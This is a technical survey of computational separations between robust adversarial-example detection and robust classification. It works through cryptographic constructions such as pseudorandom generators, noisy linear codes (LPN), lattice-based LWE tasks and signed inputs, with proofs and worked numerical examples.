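*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces World 2, which was missing from the earlier paper by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. Any computational separation is a World 2 task at distance $\epsilon/2$, since Theorem 4 guarantees a slow robust classifier at that distance.

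The follow-up's example of World 2 uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches $n/2$ bits to $n$ bits. Inputs with label 0 are random $n$-bit strings, and inputs with label 1 are outputs of the generator. A slow classifier can go through all $2^{n/2}$ possible outputs and answer 1 if the input is within $n/20$ bit flips of any of them. This works because the outputs are sparse. With $n = 1000$, a random string has less than a one in a billion chance of being within 100 flips of an output, so an attacker with 50 flips can almost never make the classifier answer 1 on it.

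This task is hard even without an attacker, because telling the two classes apart would break the generator. Adding a coordinate that contains the label makes clean inputs easy to classify but leaves attacked inputs as hard to classify as before.

### Why efficient detectors fail too

In all these tasks, a clean input has the form $(y, z)$, where the coordinate $y$ is the label and $z$ is the rest of the input. The two labels are equally likely. $z$ determines $y$, at least with overwhelming probability, but no efficient program can guess $y$ from $z$ alone with probability above $\tfrac12 + \delta$, for some negligible $\delta$.

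If the attacker flips the label coordinate of an input with label 0, the result is computationally indistinguishable from a clean input with label 1. A detector that accepts the clean inputs must therefore accept the attacked ones at almost the same rate and give them the wrong label.

To make this exact, take any efficient detector with clean risk $\alpha$, and let $a$ be the probability that it outputs the wrong label after the attacker flips the label coordinate. We can use the detector to guess $y$ from $z$:

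1. Pick a random bit $c$ and run the detector on $(c, z)$.
2. If the detector outputs $c$, guess $c$. If it rejects or outputs the other label, guess $1-c$.

Half the time, $c$ happens to equal $y$. Then $(c,z)$ is a clean input, and the guess is right exactly when the detector labels it correctly, which has probability $1-\alpha$. The other half of the time, $(c,z)$ is an attacked input, and the guess is right exactly when the attack fails, which has probability $1-a$. Overall,

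$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] = \tfrac12(1-\alpha) + \tfrac12(1-a) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-\alpha-a).$$

This can't exceed $\tfrac12 + \delta$, so $a \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\delta$. Flipping the label coordinate changes a single bit, so the detector satisfies

$$R^{1}_{\text{adv-det}} \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{negligible}.$$

A detector that gets 98% of clean inputs right is wrong on about 98% of attacked ones. For each additional percentage point of attacks it blocks, it must reject or mislabel another percentage point of clean inputs. Errors on clean inputs also count towards the robust risk, so that risk is at least the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha-2\delta$. It is never noticeably below one half, which is the risk of a function that outputs 0 on every input. The attacker needs no computing power and no access to the detector.

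In Degwekar and colleagues' proofs, the attacker overwrites the first bit, which holds the label, with a 0, so half of the inputs stay unchanged. Their definition of hardness requires an attacker that holds every efficient classifier to chance. An attacker that always flips the bit would not meet this requirement, because a classifier that outputs the opposite of the bit would be right on every flipped input. That classifier doesn't undermine the argument about detectors, because it gets every clean input wrong.

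With only two labels, checking a claimed label is as hard as computing it, because a program that could check claims could also find the label by trying both and keeping the one that passed.

### Tasks with no efficient detector at all

Whether the bound applies to a task depends on how hard it is to guess $y$ from $z$, and for which programs. For the average-case hard function, suppose a program could guess $y$ from $\text{Encode}(x, g(x) \oplus y)$. To predict $g(x)$, one could pick a random bit $r$, run the program on $\text{Encode}(x, r)$, and XOR its answer with $r$. This prediction is correct whenever the program's guess is. Since $g$ is hard to predict, no efficient program can guess $y$ noticeably better than chance, even with useful information built in. The task therefore has no efficient robust detector at any distance of one flip or more.

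The same reasoning covers the one-way permutation, because guessing $y$ from $\text{Encode}(f(x), b(x) \oplus y)$ amounts to guessing the hard-core bit from $f(x)$. It also covers the plain generator with a label coordinate, where guessing $y$ means distinguishing the generator's outputs from random strings. Ruling out detectors with built-in information requires the permutation and the generator to be secure against programs with built-in information, a standard assumption in cryptography. All three tasks have slow robust classifiers and slow robust detectors.

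### A task where only learned detectors fail

Degwekar and colleagues' task for World 4 replaces $g$ with a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which is easy to compute with the secret key $k$ but which no efficient program can distinguish from a random function without the key. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. The clean input is $(y, \text{Encode}(x, F_k(x) \oplus y))$.

A program with the key built in can decode the input, compute $F_k(x)$ and read off the label, which makes it an efficient robust classifier at $m/8$. It can also serve as an efficient detector at twice that distance, as Tramèr's theorems would lead one to expect. The code corrects $m/8$ flips, so any two codewords differ in more than $m/4$ positions. If the program rejects every input whose encoded part isn't an exact codeword and otherwise ignores the label coordinate, then $m/4$ flips can't make it output a wrong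 label.

The proof that detectors fail therefore covers only detectors that an efficient algorithm learns from examples. The guessing procedure now begins by training the detector on labelled samples. Each sample reveals the value of $F_k$ at one random point, but a fresh input almost certainly involves a new point, where the value still looks random. So every efficiently learned detector with clean risk $\alpha$ has robust risk with detection of at least $1-\alpha-\text{negligible}$.

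### The statistical query task

Bubeck and colleagues' first paper, which introduced the label coordinate, uses no cryptography. Its hardness result applies to statistical query algorithms, which never see individual examples. They submit a function with values between 0 and 1 and receive its average over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$. Most standard learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description.

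The construction starts with two distributions on the real line that share their first $m$ moments (the averages of $t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and so on) with a standard Gaussian but are concentrated around different points. For example, a variable that equals $-1$ or $1$ with probability 1/2 each has the Gaussian's first three moments, 0, 1 and 0. So does a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. Yet no value of one is within 0.7 of any value of the other. For larger $m$, the gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Bubeck and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to smooth the distributions.

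They then hide these distributions in $d$-dimensional space. In $k$ secret directions, the data follow the first distribution if the label is 0 and the second if it is 1. In all other directions the data are Gaussian. A program that knows the secret directions can classify an input by checking which set of points most of its $k$ values are close to, and this classifier is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. The label coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other.

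A statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$ to learn a robust classifier, even if $\tau$ is exponentially small in a power of $d$. Bubeck and colleagues' proof of this bound can be used to extend it to detectors. The guessing argument doesn't extend it directly, because the bound is on queries rather than computing time. The proof shows that with fewer queries, for nearly every choice of secret directions, all the algorithm's queries can be answered as if both classes were pure Gaussian noise. (The label coordinate is known for each class, so it doesn't affect this.) Given such answers, the algorithm produces a detector that doesn't depend on the secret directions.

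We can then treat the finished detector as two more queries. The first measures how often it outputs label 0 when the label coordinate is 0, and the second measures how often it outputs label 1 when the coordinate is $\rho$. For nearly every choice of directions, each frequency is within $\tau$ of its value on Gaussian noise, whichever class the remaining coordinates come from. The detector therefore accepts attacked inputs with the wrong label almost as often as it labels clean inputs correctly, and its robust risk with detection at $\rho$ is at least $1-\alpha-2\tau$.

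So the argument holds, but again only for learned detectors, since anyone who knows the secret directions can write a fast, robust classifier. Unlike the cryptographic versions, it rules out learned detectors even when they have unlimited time to answer, because a query can be any function, however hard to compute.

This task also shows why a separation must compare detectors at $\epsilon$ with classifiers at $\epsilon/2$. If $\epsilon$ is below $\rho$, a detector can accept only inputs whose label coordinate is exactly 0 or exactly $\rho$, and no attack can turn one into the other. If $\epsilon$ is at least $\rho/2$, the attacker can move every label coordinate to $\rho/2$, which leaves a learned classifier with no usable information. So when $\epsilon$ is between $\rho/2$ and $\rho$, detection is easy but classification at the same distance is hard. At $\epsilon/2$, though, a classifier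 only has to check whether the label coordinate is above or below $\rho/2$, so the detector's advantage is exactly the factor of two that Tramèr's theorem allows.

Hardness for statistical queries does not prove hardness for all efficient algorithms. Nearest-neighbour classification falls outside the statistical query model, and so does solving systems of linear equations over finite fields. Bubeck and colleagues identify solving such systems as the only known way around an exponential lower bound of this kind. They conjectured that their task is hard for every efficient algorithm.

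*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) supplied evidence for this by studying a closely related problem, in which Gaussian data carry a noisy periodic pattern along one secret direction. An efficient algorithm for that problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard. According to *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), the classical hardness of a lattice problem is also enough. For any version of the task where no efficient learner can tell either class from Gaussian noise, the original guessing argument rules out every efficiently learned detector.

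### A trapdoor generator and its flaw

The main construction in Bubeck and colleagues' follow-up is a World 4 task built from a trapdoor generator, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key is a pair of large primes, and the generator works modulo their product $N$. It starts from a seed that is a perfect square modulo $N$, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even. With the primes 7 and 11 and the seed 4, the successive roots are 9, 25 and 16 (for instance, $9^2 = 81 = 77 + 4$), so the output begins 1, 1, 0. Taking these roots is easy with the primes but as hard as factoring $N$ without them.

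Inputs with label 1 consist of a seed followed by the generator's output, and inputs with label 0 are random strings. Bubeck and colleagues claimed that the key gives an efficient robust classifier, which would recompute the output from the seed and compare. But Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed that an attacker can flip bits of the seed, after which the recomputed output is unrelated to the rest of the string. The key holder can try undoing every combination of $c$ flips, but this takes about $n^c$ steps, which is efficient only if $c$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. In the conference version of their work, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the problem and adopt Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan's repair, encoding the whole string with an error-correcting code.

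After the repair, and with a label coordinate added, the key holder has an efficient robust detector but learners do not, as on the pseudorandom function task. The hardness theorem guarantees only that each efficient learner fails for some choice of primes, so the conclusion about learned detectors is limited in the same way.

In the unrepaired task, the key holder can quickly check whether a string is an intact output of the generator, but has no known way to recognise one with many damaged bits. This asymmetry could favour a detector that rejects whatever fails the check, but here it protects only the random strings, which an attacker can't turn into intact outputs. An attacker can still take a generator output, flip its label coordinate and damage enough of its seed that the result passes for a random string with label 0, which has no structure to check. A detector could benefit on every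 input only if both classes consisted of strings that are easy to check but hard to repair, such as the codewords of a random linear code.

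## A task where detecting is easy and classifying is hard

Degwekar and colleagues built a task of this kind. A clean input is a random codeword of a random linear code, with every bit flipped if the label is 1. They used the task to show that a slow robust classifier can exist where no efficient one does. They didn't consider detectors, but an efficient one is easy to add. It withstands changes to 25% of the bits, while random changes to 10% reduce every efficient classifier to guessing. The claim about classifiers depends on an unproven assumption from cryptography.

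This is a computational separation in the sense defined at the start. Neither Degwekar and colleagues nor Tramèr states it, but it follows from their results by the argument below. Gluch and colleagues, who cite both papers, describe Tramèr's equivalence as holding "if computation is disregarded", a qualification that is necessary if the assumption is true.

### Detecting with parity checks

The task uses a random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of bits with $n$ rows and $m = 8n$ columns. The code $C$ consists of all strings $s\mathbf{A}$, where $s$ is an $n$-bit string, so it has $2^n$ codewords of length $8n$. Inputs with label 0 are uniformly random elements of $C$, and inputs with label 1 are uniformly random elements of $C + \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the string of all 1s.

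The 7-bit Hamming code gives a miniature version. Its 16 codewords are the strings that satisfy three parity checks:

$$x_1+x_3+x_5+x_7=0,\quad x_2+x_3+x_6+x_7=0,\quad x_4+x_5+x_6+x_7=0.$$

Eight of the 16 clean inputs have an even number of 1s, and these eight form a linear code of their own. They get label 0. Flipping every bit of these strings produces the other eight, which get label 1. The three checks test whether a string could be a clean input, and a fourth sum, over all seven bits, gives the label. If an attacker flips the first two bits of 0110011, which has label 0, the result is 1010011. This fails the first check, so the detector rejects it. The nearest clean inputs with label 1, such as 1000011, are three flips away from 0110011.

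The full-size detector works the same way. Every clean input satisfies $7n-1$ independent parity checks, and one more check holds for label 0 and fails for label 1. The detector rejects any string that fails one of the first $7n-1$ checks, and otherwise reads the label from the last one. It makes no errors on clean inputs and takes about $56n^2$ single-bit operations per input.

A learner can find these checks from a modest number of examples. The chance that $n + 20$ random codewords fail to span the whole code is below one in a million. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then yields every check that the codewords satisfy. The learner needs only one example with label 1 to tell which checks hold for both classes.

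### How far apart the two classes are

The detector gives a wrong label only if the attacker turns a clean input into a clean input of the other class. If $y$ and $y'$ are codewords, then $y$ and $y' + \mathbf{1}$ differ where $y + y'$ has a 0. Since $y + y'$ is also a codeword, the distance between the classes is the smallest number of 0s in any codeword.

A counting argument bounds this number. For every nonzero $s$, the string $s\mathbf{A}$ is uniformly random over the choice of $\mathbf{A}$. For $\delta$ below one half, the fraction of $m$-bit strings with at most $\delta m$ zeros is at most $2^{-(1-H(\delta))m}$, where

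$$H(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

There are $2^n$ choices of $s$, so the probability that some codeword has so few zeros is at most $2^{\,n - 8n(1-H(\delta))}$. This bound approaches zero as $n$ grows if $H(\delta) < 7/8$, which holds for $\delta$ up to about 0.295. So the two classes are almost certainly at least about $0.295m$ flips apart. Counting 1s instead of 0s gives the same bound on the distance between two codewords of $C$.

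For $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 8{,}000$ and $\delta = 1/4$, $H(\delta) \approx 0.811$ and the exponent is about $1{,}000 - 1{,}510 = -510$. No attack with 2,000 flips can turn one class into the other, except with probability about $2^{-510}$, so the detector is robust at $\epsilon = 2{,}000$. The slow classifier of Theorem 4 is robust at 1,000 flips because it can go through all $2^{1001}$ possible clean inputs and output the label of the nearest one.

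### Learning parity with noise

Correcting errors in an arbitrary linear code is hard. In 1978, Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg proved that, given a linear code, a string and a number $t$, deciding whether some codeword lies within $t$ flips of the string is NP-complete. Their theorem concerns the worst case, though, and $t$ can be so large that several codewords lie within $t$ flips.

The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption concerns typical codes and typical errors instead. Pick a random matrix $\mathbf{A}$, a random secret $s$ and a random string $e$ with exactly $t$ ones. The assumption is that

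$$(\mathbf{A},\ s\mathbf{A} + e) \quad\text{and}\quad (\mathbf{A},\ r)$$

are computationally indistinguishable, where $r$ is a uniformly random string. Each bit of $s\mathbf{A}+e$ is the parity of some of the secret's bits, and a fraction $t/m$ of these parities are wrong. According to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), cryptographers and learning theorists have relied on assumptions of this type since the early 1990s.

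Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would recover $s$ from about $n$ of these parities. But elimination works by adding equations, and the errors accumulate. If 10% of the equations are wrong, a sum of $w$ of them is right with probability about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.8^w$. For $w = 20$ this is 50.6%, and elimination on a thousand unknowns adds up hundreds of equations.

The same effect explains why the detector's parity checks don't help correct errors. At $n = 1{,}000$, a typical check found by elimination involves around 500 of the 8,000 bits. After 800 random flips, it is almost equally likely to fail or hold, whichever class the clean input came from. The failed checks therefore prove that the input was tampered with but provide almost no usable information about its label.

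Ordinary LPN isn't enough, because it concerns algorithms that first see the code when they get the problem. A classifier for one fixed code could contain useful facts about that code that took a very long time to compute. Degwekar and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption about LPN with preprocessing, in which an algorithm with unlimited time first studies $\mathbf{A}$ and writes advice of polynomial length. An efficient algorithm then receives the advice along with $\mathbf{A}$ and tries to tell $s\mathbf{A}+e$ from a random string. They assume that the efficient algorithm still fails when $t/m$ is a constant, such as 0.1.

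### Why efficient classifiers can only guess

The attacker flips a random 10% of the bits. This takes no knowledge of the code or the classifier.

Let $R$ be any efficient classifier, and let $u$ be the probability that it outputs 0 on a random string. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that it outputs 0 on attacked inputs with true labels 0 and 1.

1. An attacked input with label 0 is a noisy codeword. If the advice is the program $R$ itself, the assumption implies that $p_0$ and $u$ differ by at most some negligible $\delta$.
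2. An attacked input with label 1 is a noisy codeword with every bit flipped. Consider the program that flips every bit of its input and then runs $R$. It is also efficient, and flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string. The assumption therefore implies that $p_1$ and $u$ differ by at most $\delta$ too.
3. With the two labels equally likely, the accuracy of $R$ on attacked inputs is

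$$\tfrac12 p_0 + \tfrac12(1-p_1) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_0-p_1) \le \tfrac12 + \delta.$$

Since the preprocessing has no time limit, it can search through all programs of a given polynomial size and pick the best one for each code. So for all but a negligible fraction of codes, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than chance, even with secrets built in.

At $\epsilon = m/4$, the parity-check detector has a robust risk with detection of 0. Every efficient classifier has a robust risk of at least $\tfrac12 - \delta$ at $m/10$, and therefore also at the larger value $\epsilon/2 = m/8$.

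The guessing argument against detectors on the label-coordinate tasks does not apply to this detector. In those tasks, one flip produced what looked like a clean input of the other class. The attacked inputs in this task look like random strings, which the detector rejects.

Degwekar and colleagues use the 10% figure in their overview, but the formal version, Theorem 5.6, lets the attacker flip $2n$ bits (25%), which is too many for a separation. By linearity, every clean input has one of the opposite class about $2.36n$ flips away, so some string lies within about $1.18n$ flips of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. An attacker with $2n$ flips can therefore defeat even a classifier with unlimited time. The theorem's hardness proof is valid, but at that distance it doesn't show what a classifier loses by having limited computing time.

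### How hard the example is in practice

The best-known approach to decoding the 8,000-bit code is a method Prange proposed in 1962, which guesses $n$ positions that contain no errors. If the guess is right, those bits determine the codeword by linear algebra. A right guess is easy to recognise because the resulting codeword is close to the input.

With 800 random flips among 8,000 bits, the probability that 1,000 random positions are all unflipped is

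$$\binom{7200}{1000}\Big/\binom{8000}{1000} \approx 10^{-49}.$$

The rough estimate $0.9^{1000} \approx 10^{-46}$ is too high because the positions are all different. A classifier using this method would need about $10^{49}$ guesses per input.

With only 50 flips, one guess in about 800 succeeds, so this code has a practical classifier that is robust at 50 flips. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) calls Prange's method "essentially still the best" in asymptotic terms. The method runs in polynomial time as long as the fraction of flipped bits is of order $(\log n)/n$, which means $O(\log n)$ flips. Researchers since Prange have reduced the constant in the exponent from about 0.058 to 0.047 in the hardest cases, but the running time is still exponential.

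### How much to trust the assumption

The case that ordinary LPN is hard at constant noise is fairly strong. The best-known algorithm for it is due to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that this algorithm looks for small groups of noisy equations that add up to a single bit of the secret, so errors have less chance to accumulate. It takes time $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$ and needs about as many equations, but an input in this task supplies only $8n$. Degwekar and colleagues also cite an algorithm by Lyubashevsky that needs only polynomially many equations but takes time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes a widely held conjecture that LPN stays hard even when the noise rate falls to about $1/\sqrt n$, far below 10%.

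LPN lacks a strong link to worst-case problems. For some lattice problems, breaking random instances would mean solving the hardest instances of a related problem. According to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, the known results of this type for LPN reduce a worst-case problem with very few errors to LPN with noise extremely close to one half. They don't cover a noise rate of 10%.

The separation needs the preprocessing variant, which is less studied. Decoding with preprocessing is NP-hard in the worst case, but again that doesn't settle whether it is hard for typical codes. In the most relevant work, Bogdanov and colleagues found an algorithm that does benefit from preprocessing. Its advice is a collection of unusually sparse parity checks. A check on few bits is less likely to include a flipped one, so the number of failed checks shows roughly how far an input is from the code.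 The algorithm corrects errors by flipping whichever bits reduce that number.

For codes whose length is polynomially larger than $n$, this works in polynomial time up to a noise rate of order $(\log n)^2/n$, compared with $(\log n)/n$ for Prange's method. So the assumption that LPN stays hard with preprocessing is false at that noise rate. Preprocessing can matter, but the result does not undermine the separation at 10% noise, which is a far higher rate.

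In the 8,000-bit code, for example, the same counting as before shows that the sparsest parity checks involve roughly 140 bits. With 800 random flips, such a check still holds with a probability that exceeds one half by only about $10^{-14}$. A reliable answer would require combining something like $10^{27}$ of these checks, and the number grows exponentially with $n$. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that, for most codes, no method that counts failures in a polynomial-size list of checks and compares the count with a threshold can get beyond $(\log n)^2/n$. Nobody can currently rule out that other methods could.

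The same task supports a weaker conclusion if we assume only ordinary LPN, not the preprocessing variant. An efficient learner can find the robust detector from about $n$ examples, but no efficient learner can find a robust classifier, even if one exists.

### What this means for an efficient reduction

Tramèr left open whether Theorem 4 has an efficient version. Such a version would turn the parity-check detector into a classifier whose existence would contradict the preprocessing assumption. So if the assumption holds, Theorem 4 has no efficient version.

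The earlier lookup-table argument needed no assumption, but it covered only reductions that treat the detector as a black box. The linear code also rules out reductions that read the detector's program. The reduction may even run for unlimited time and draw any number of examples, because this counts as preprocessing, as long as the classifier it produces is efficient.

Degwekar and colleagues make their assumption for every constant noise rate. If it holds in that form, a reduction that gives up more distance, promising robustness only at $\epsilon/10$ or $\epsilon/1{,}000$, would also fail. For random linear codes, efficient classifiers are known to tolerate on the order of $\log n$ flips, while the detector tolerates a constant fraction of $8n$.

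This does not rule out efficient reductions for detectors with additional structure. Bogdanov and colleagues point to Reed–Solomon codes, which have fast algorithms that correct errors up to half the minimum distance. For a classification task built on such a code, detecting and classifying would differ only by the factor of two in distance.

### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

A second task from Degwekar and colleagues does have an efficient robust classifier, but only its designer can find it. The designer hides a set of sparse parity checks among dense ones:

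1. Pick a random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with $n$ rows and $8n$ columns, and a random $n \times n$ matrix $\mathbf{S}$.
2. Pick a matrix $\mathbf{E}$ with $n$ sparse rows, each with exactly $t$ ones, where $t$ is an odd number slightly below $\sqrt n/3$.
3. Let the rows of $\mathbf{A}$ and of $\mathbf{SA}+\mathbf{E}$ be the parity checks of the code. Strings that satisfy all $2n$ checks have label 0, and the same strings with every bit flipped have label 1.

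The rows of $\mathbf{SA}$ are sums of rows of $\mathbf{A}$, so subtracting them from $\mathbf{SA}+\mathbf{E}$ leaves $\mathbf{E}$. Every row of $\mathbf{E}$ is therefore also a valid parity check for label 0. But each row of $\mathbf{SA}+\mathbf{E}$ is an LPN sample, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know $\mathbf{S}$.

The designer classifies an input by counting how many of the $n$ hidden checks fail. With $n = 10{,}000$, inputs have 80,000 bits and each hidden check involves $t = 31$ of them. A clean input with label 0 passes every hidden check. One with label 1 fails every hidden check, because each check involves an odd number of bits and all of them are flipped. With overwhelming probability, no bit appears in more than 31 hidden checks, so an attacker with 100 flips can change the outcome of at most 3,100. At most 3,100 checks then fail for label 0, and at least 6,900 fail for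 label 1. A threshold of $n/2$ separates the two. (The paper sets the threshold at $n$, which is a slip, since there are only $n$ hidden checks.)

A learner can recover the dense checks from clean examples and use them as a detector. To turn one class into the other, an attacker must change the outcome of all 10,000 hidden checks, which takes at least 323 flips. The learned detector is therefore robust at 200 flips, twice the distance at which the designer's classifier is robust. Yet if ordinary LPN is hard, 31 random flips reduce every efficiently learned classifier to chance accuracy. The proof first replaces the designer's checks with random ones, then replaces the noisy input with a random string. No efficient learner can distinguish either replacement from the original.

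The construction is essentially a public-key encryption scheme that Alekhnovich published in 2003. The label is the message, the noisy input is the ciphertext and $\mathbf{E}$ is the private key. The scheme needs a noise rate of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the hidden checks become useless at higher rates. Nobody knows how to hide such a key in a code at a constant noise rate, which is consistent with the assumption that no useful advice exists at that rate.

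### A version for changes to every coordinate

In research on images, the attacker can typically change every pixel by a small amount, rather than change a limited number of bits. Degwekar and colleagues give a version of the task for this kind of attack, based on the learning with errors (LWE) problem. LWE replaces the bits in LPN with whole numbers modulo a large prime $q$, and the few flips with small errors in every coordinate. Inputs with label 0 are the vectors $s\mathbf{A}$ modulo $q$. Inputs with label 1 are the same vectors with $q/2$, rounded to a whole number, added to every coordinate modulo $q$. The distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate, counting 0 as the number after $q-1$.

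The detector again uses linear equations modulo $q$. Its robustness follows from another counting argument. The paper sets the number of coordinates to $m = n\log_2 q + 2n$. A random vector is within $q/4$ of a given vector in every coordinate with probability about $2^{-m}$, and each class contains $q^n = 2^{n \log_2 q}$ vectors. So the chance that the classes come within $q/4$ of each other is about $2^{-2n}$.

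With $n = 100$ and a prime near one million, inputs have about 2,200 coordinates. The detector tolerates changes of up to 250,000 in every coordinate, and a classifier that uses exhaustive search tolerates up to 125,000. The attacker adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 10,000, cut off at 100,000. If LWE with preprocessing is hard at this noise level, the accuracy of every efficient classifier falls to that of guessing as $n$ grows. This is a computational separation for the largest-coordinate metric, again obtained by combining the published hardness result with a detector.

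In a trapdoor version of this task, the designer can generate an almost perfectly random $\mathbf{A}$ together with a set of hidden relations. Under each relation, certain coordinates of a clean input with label 0 add up to 0 modulo $q$. Changes smaller than $q/4m$ per coordinate move each sum by less than $q/4$, whereas adding $q/2$ to every coordinate moves any sum with an odd number of terms by about $q/2$. In the example, a classifier that uses these relations is robust to changes of only about 114 per coordinate, compared with 125,000 for exhaustive search. As with LPN, the trapdoor works only at low noise.

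In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, found by an internal version of its model Claude. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, writes that the attack solves a structured form of LWE faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than those in use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that three companion papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. The lattice separation would fail only if an efficient classifier could solve the unstructured problem at this noise level, so a faster attack alone doesn't undo it. The attack is still a reason to prefer the version based on codes,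 which doesn't rely on lattices.

### The detector also rejects harmless noise

The parity-check detector rejects an input if a single bit is wrong, whether an attacker or a faulty cable changed it. As Chen and colleagues observe, the definition of robust detection lets a detector reject even infinitesimal changes without incurring any error. A possible objection is that the separation only exploits this leniency, since real photographs and recordings always contain some noise.

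Suppose that clean inputs in the linear-code task were noisy, with a random 1% of their bits flipped. The detector would then have to accept noisy codewords, and telling those from random strings is the LPN problem. Under the preprocessing assumption at a noise rate of 1%, clean inputs with either label would also look like random strings, so no efficient program could label even clean inputs better than chance. Adding a label coordinate would make clean inputs easy to label again, but then the guessing argument would rule out efficient detectors.

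The separation survives a small amount of noise. Suppose clean inputs in the 8,000-bit example can have up to 50 flipped bits. A detector can use Prange's method to search for a possible noiseless input within 50 flips, which takes about 800 guesses per success, and reject if several thousand guesses find none. A wrong label can get through only if the clean noise, the attack and the detector's correction total more than 2,000 flips, so the detector is robust to attacks of 1,900 flips. Efficient classifiers still fail after 800 random flips, because a string that already looks random still looks random after noise is added. In general, the detector can tolerate on the order of $\log n$ noisy bits this way, a vanishing fraction of the input.

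Chen and colleagues propose penalizing a detector for each rejection according to how small the change to the input was. Under one of their rules, rejecting an unaltered input incurs the full penalty, and the penalty falls linearly to zero as the size of the change reaches $\epsilon$. The improved detector does badly under this rule, because an attacker can flip 51 bits of a noiseless codeword and trigger a rejection that incurs about 97% of the full penalty. But if rejections are penalized only when 50 or fewer bits have changed, the detector incurs almost no penalty, and the gap between it and every efficient classifier remains.

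## Digital signatures and attackers who cannot forge them

The linear-code detector withstands even attackers with unlimited computing power. Garg and colleagues require a classifier to withstand only attackers with bounded computing power. In their main example, each input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. Against bounded attackers, this allows detection at distances far more than twice as large as any efficient classifier can handle, under a weaker assumption than the linear code needs.

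Limiting the attacker to efficient computation may not help. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) shows that when an input's coordinates are independent of one another, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing a vanishing fraction of the coordinates. This result does not apply to signed inputs, because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

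### How a digital signature works

A signature scheme consists of three efficient programs. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message, and the third uses the verification key to check the signature. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger who knows the verification key and has seen one signed message has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a different message.

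Lamport's 1979 scheme signs a one-bit message using a one-way function $f$. The signer picks two random strings $r_0$ and $r_1$ and publishes $f(r_0)$ and $f(r_1)$ as the verification key. The signature of 0 is $r_0$ and the signature of 1 is $r_1$, and anyone can check either by applying $f$. Someone who has seen the signature of 0 would have to invert $f$ to sign 1. A forger with unlimited computing power can do this by trying every string.

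Secure schemes for longer messages exist if one-way functions do. Garg and colleagues also want very short signatures, whose length $\ell(n)$ is at most a fixed power of $\log n$, so they assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

### Signing the input

The construction starts from any task and any classifier $h$ for it, however fragile. Each input $x$ of the old task becomes

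$$(x,\ \sigma,\ [\mathsf{vk}]),$$

where $\sigma$ is a signature of $x$ and $[\mathsf{vk}]$ is the verification key, encoded with an error-correcting code. The label stays the same. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs $h(x)$, and otherwise it rejects.

Every input gets a fresh pair of keys, because with one pair for the whole task, only the holder of the signing key could generate examples, and the classifier would have to get the verification key separately. But fresh keys let an attacker generate a new key pair, sign an altered $x'$ and replace the verification key. The error-correcting code prevents this, since the decoder recovers the original key unless the attacker changes a large share of its encoded bits.

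Suppose the encoded key has 100,000 bits, the code corrects 10,000 flips, signatures have 500 bits, and five flips are enough to fool $h$. A bounded attacker with 10,000 flips can't change the decoded key, so they would have to forge a signature for some $x' \neq x$ to fool the new classifier. With at most 505 flips, an unbounded attacker can flip the five bits that fool $h$, compute a valid signature for the result, and write it over the old one.

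Garg and colleagues state this in general in Theorem 8. Let $\alpha$ be the clean risk of $h$, and let the code correct $\rho n$ flipped bits in an $n$-bit encoded key, for some constant $\rho$.

- Against bounded attackers with $\rho n$ flips, the new classifier has risk at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount.
- Against unbounded attackers with $b + \ell(n)$ flips, its risk is at least as high as the risk of $h$ against $b$ flips.

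The classifier tolerates a linear number of flips from computationally bounded attackers, but if a few flips fool $h$, an unbounded attacker can fool the classifier with only a polylogarithmic number.

Theorem 8 concerns only one classifier, and the original task may have a better one. Corollary 9 therefore starts from a task that no efficient learner can solve robustly, such as the label-coordinate tasks of Degwekar and colleagues and Bubeck and colleagues. Even after signatures are added to the task, every efficient learner fails against computationally unbounded attackers, but the classifier that checks signatures withstands bounded ones.

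Garg and colleagues put the risk in the first half of this corollary at nearly 1, but for these two-label tasks it should be one half, the same as before signatures were added. The earlier guessing argument still applies to detectors, except that whoever guesses the label coordinate must also generate a key pair and sign the result. If the guess is wrong, the detector receives exactly the kind of input that an unbounded forger would produce.

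### A version that never rejects

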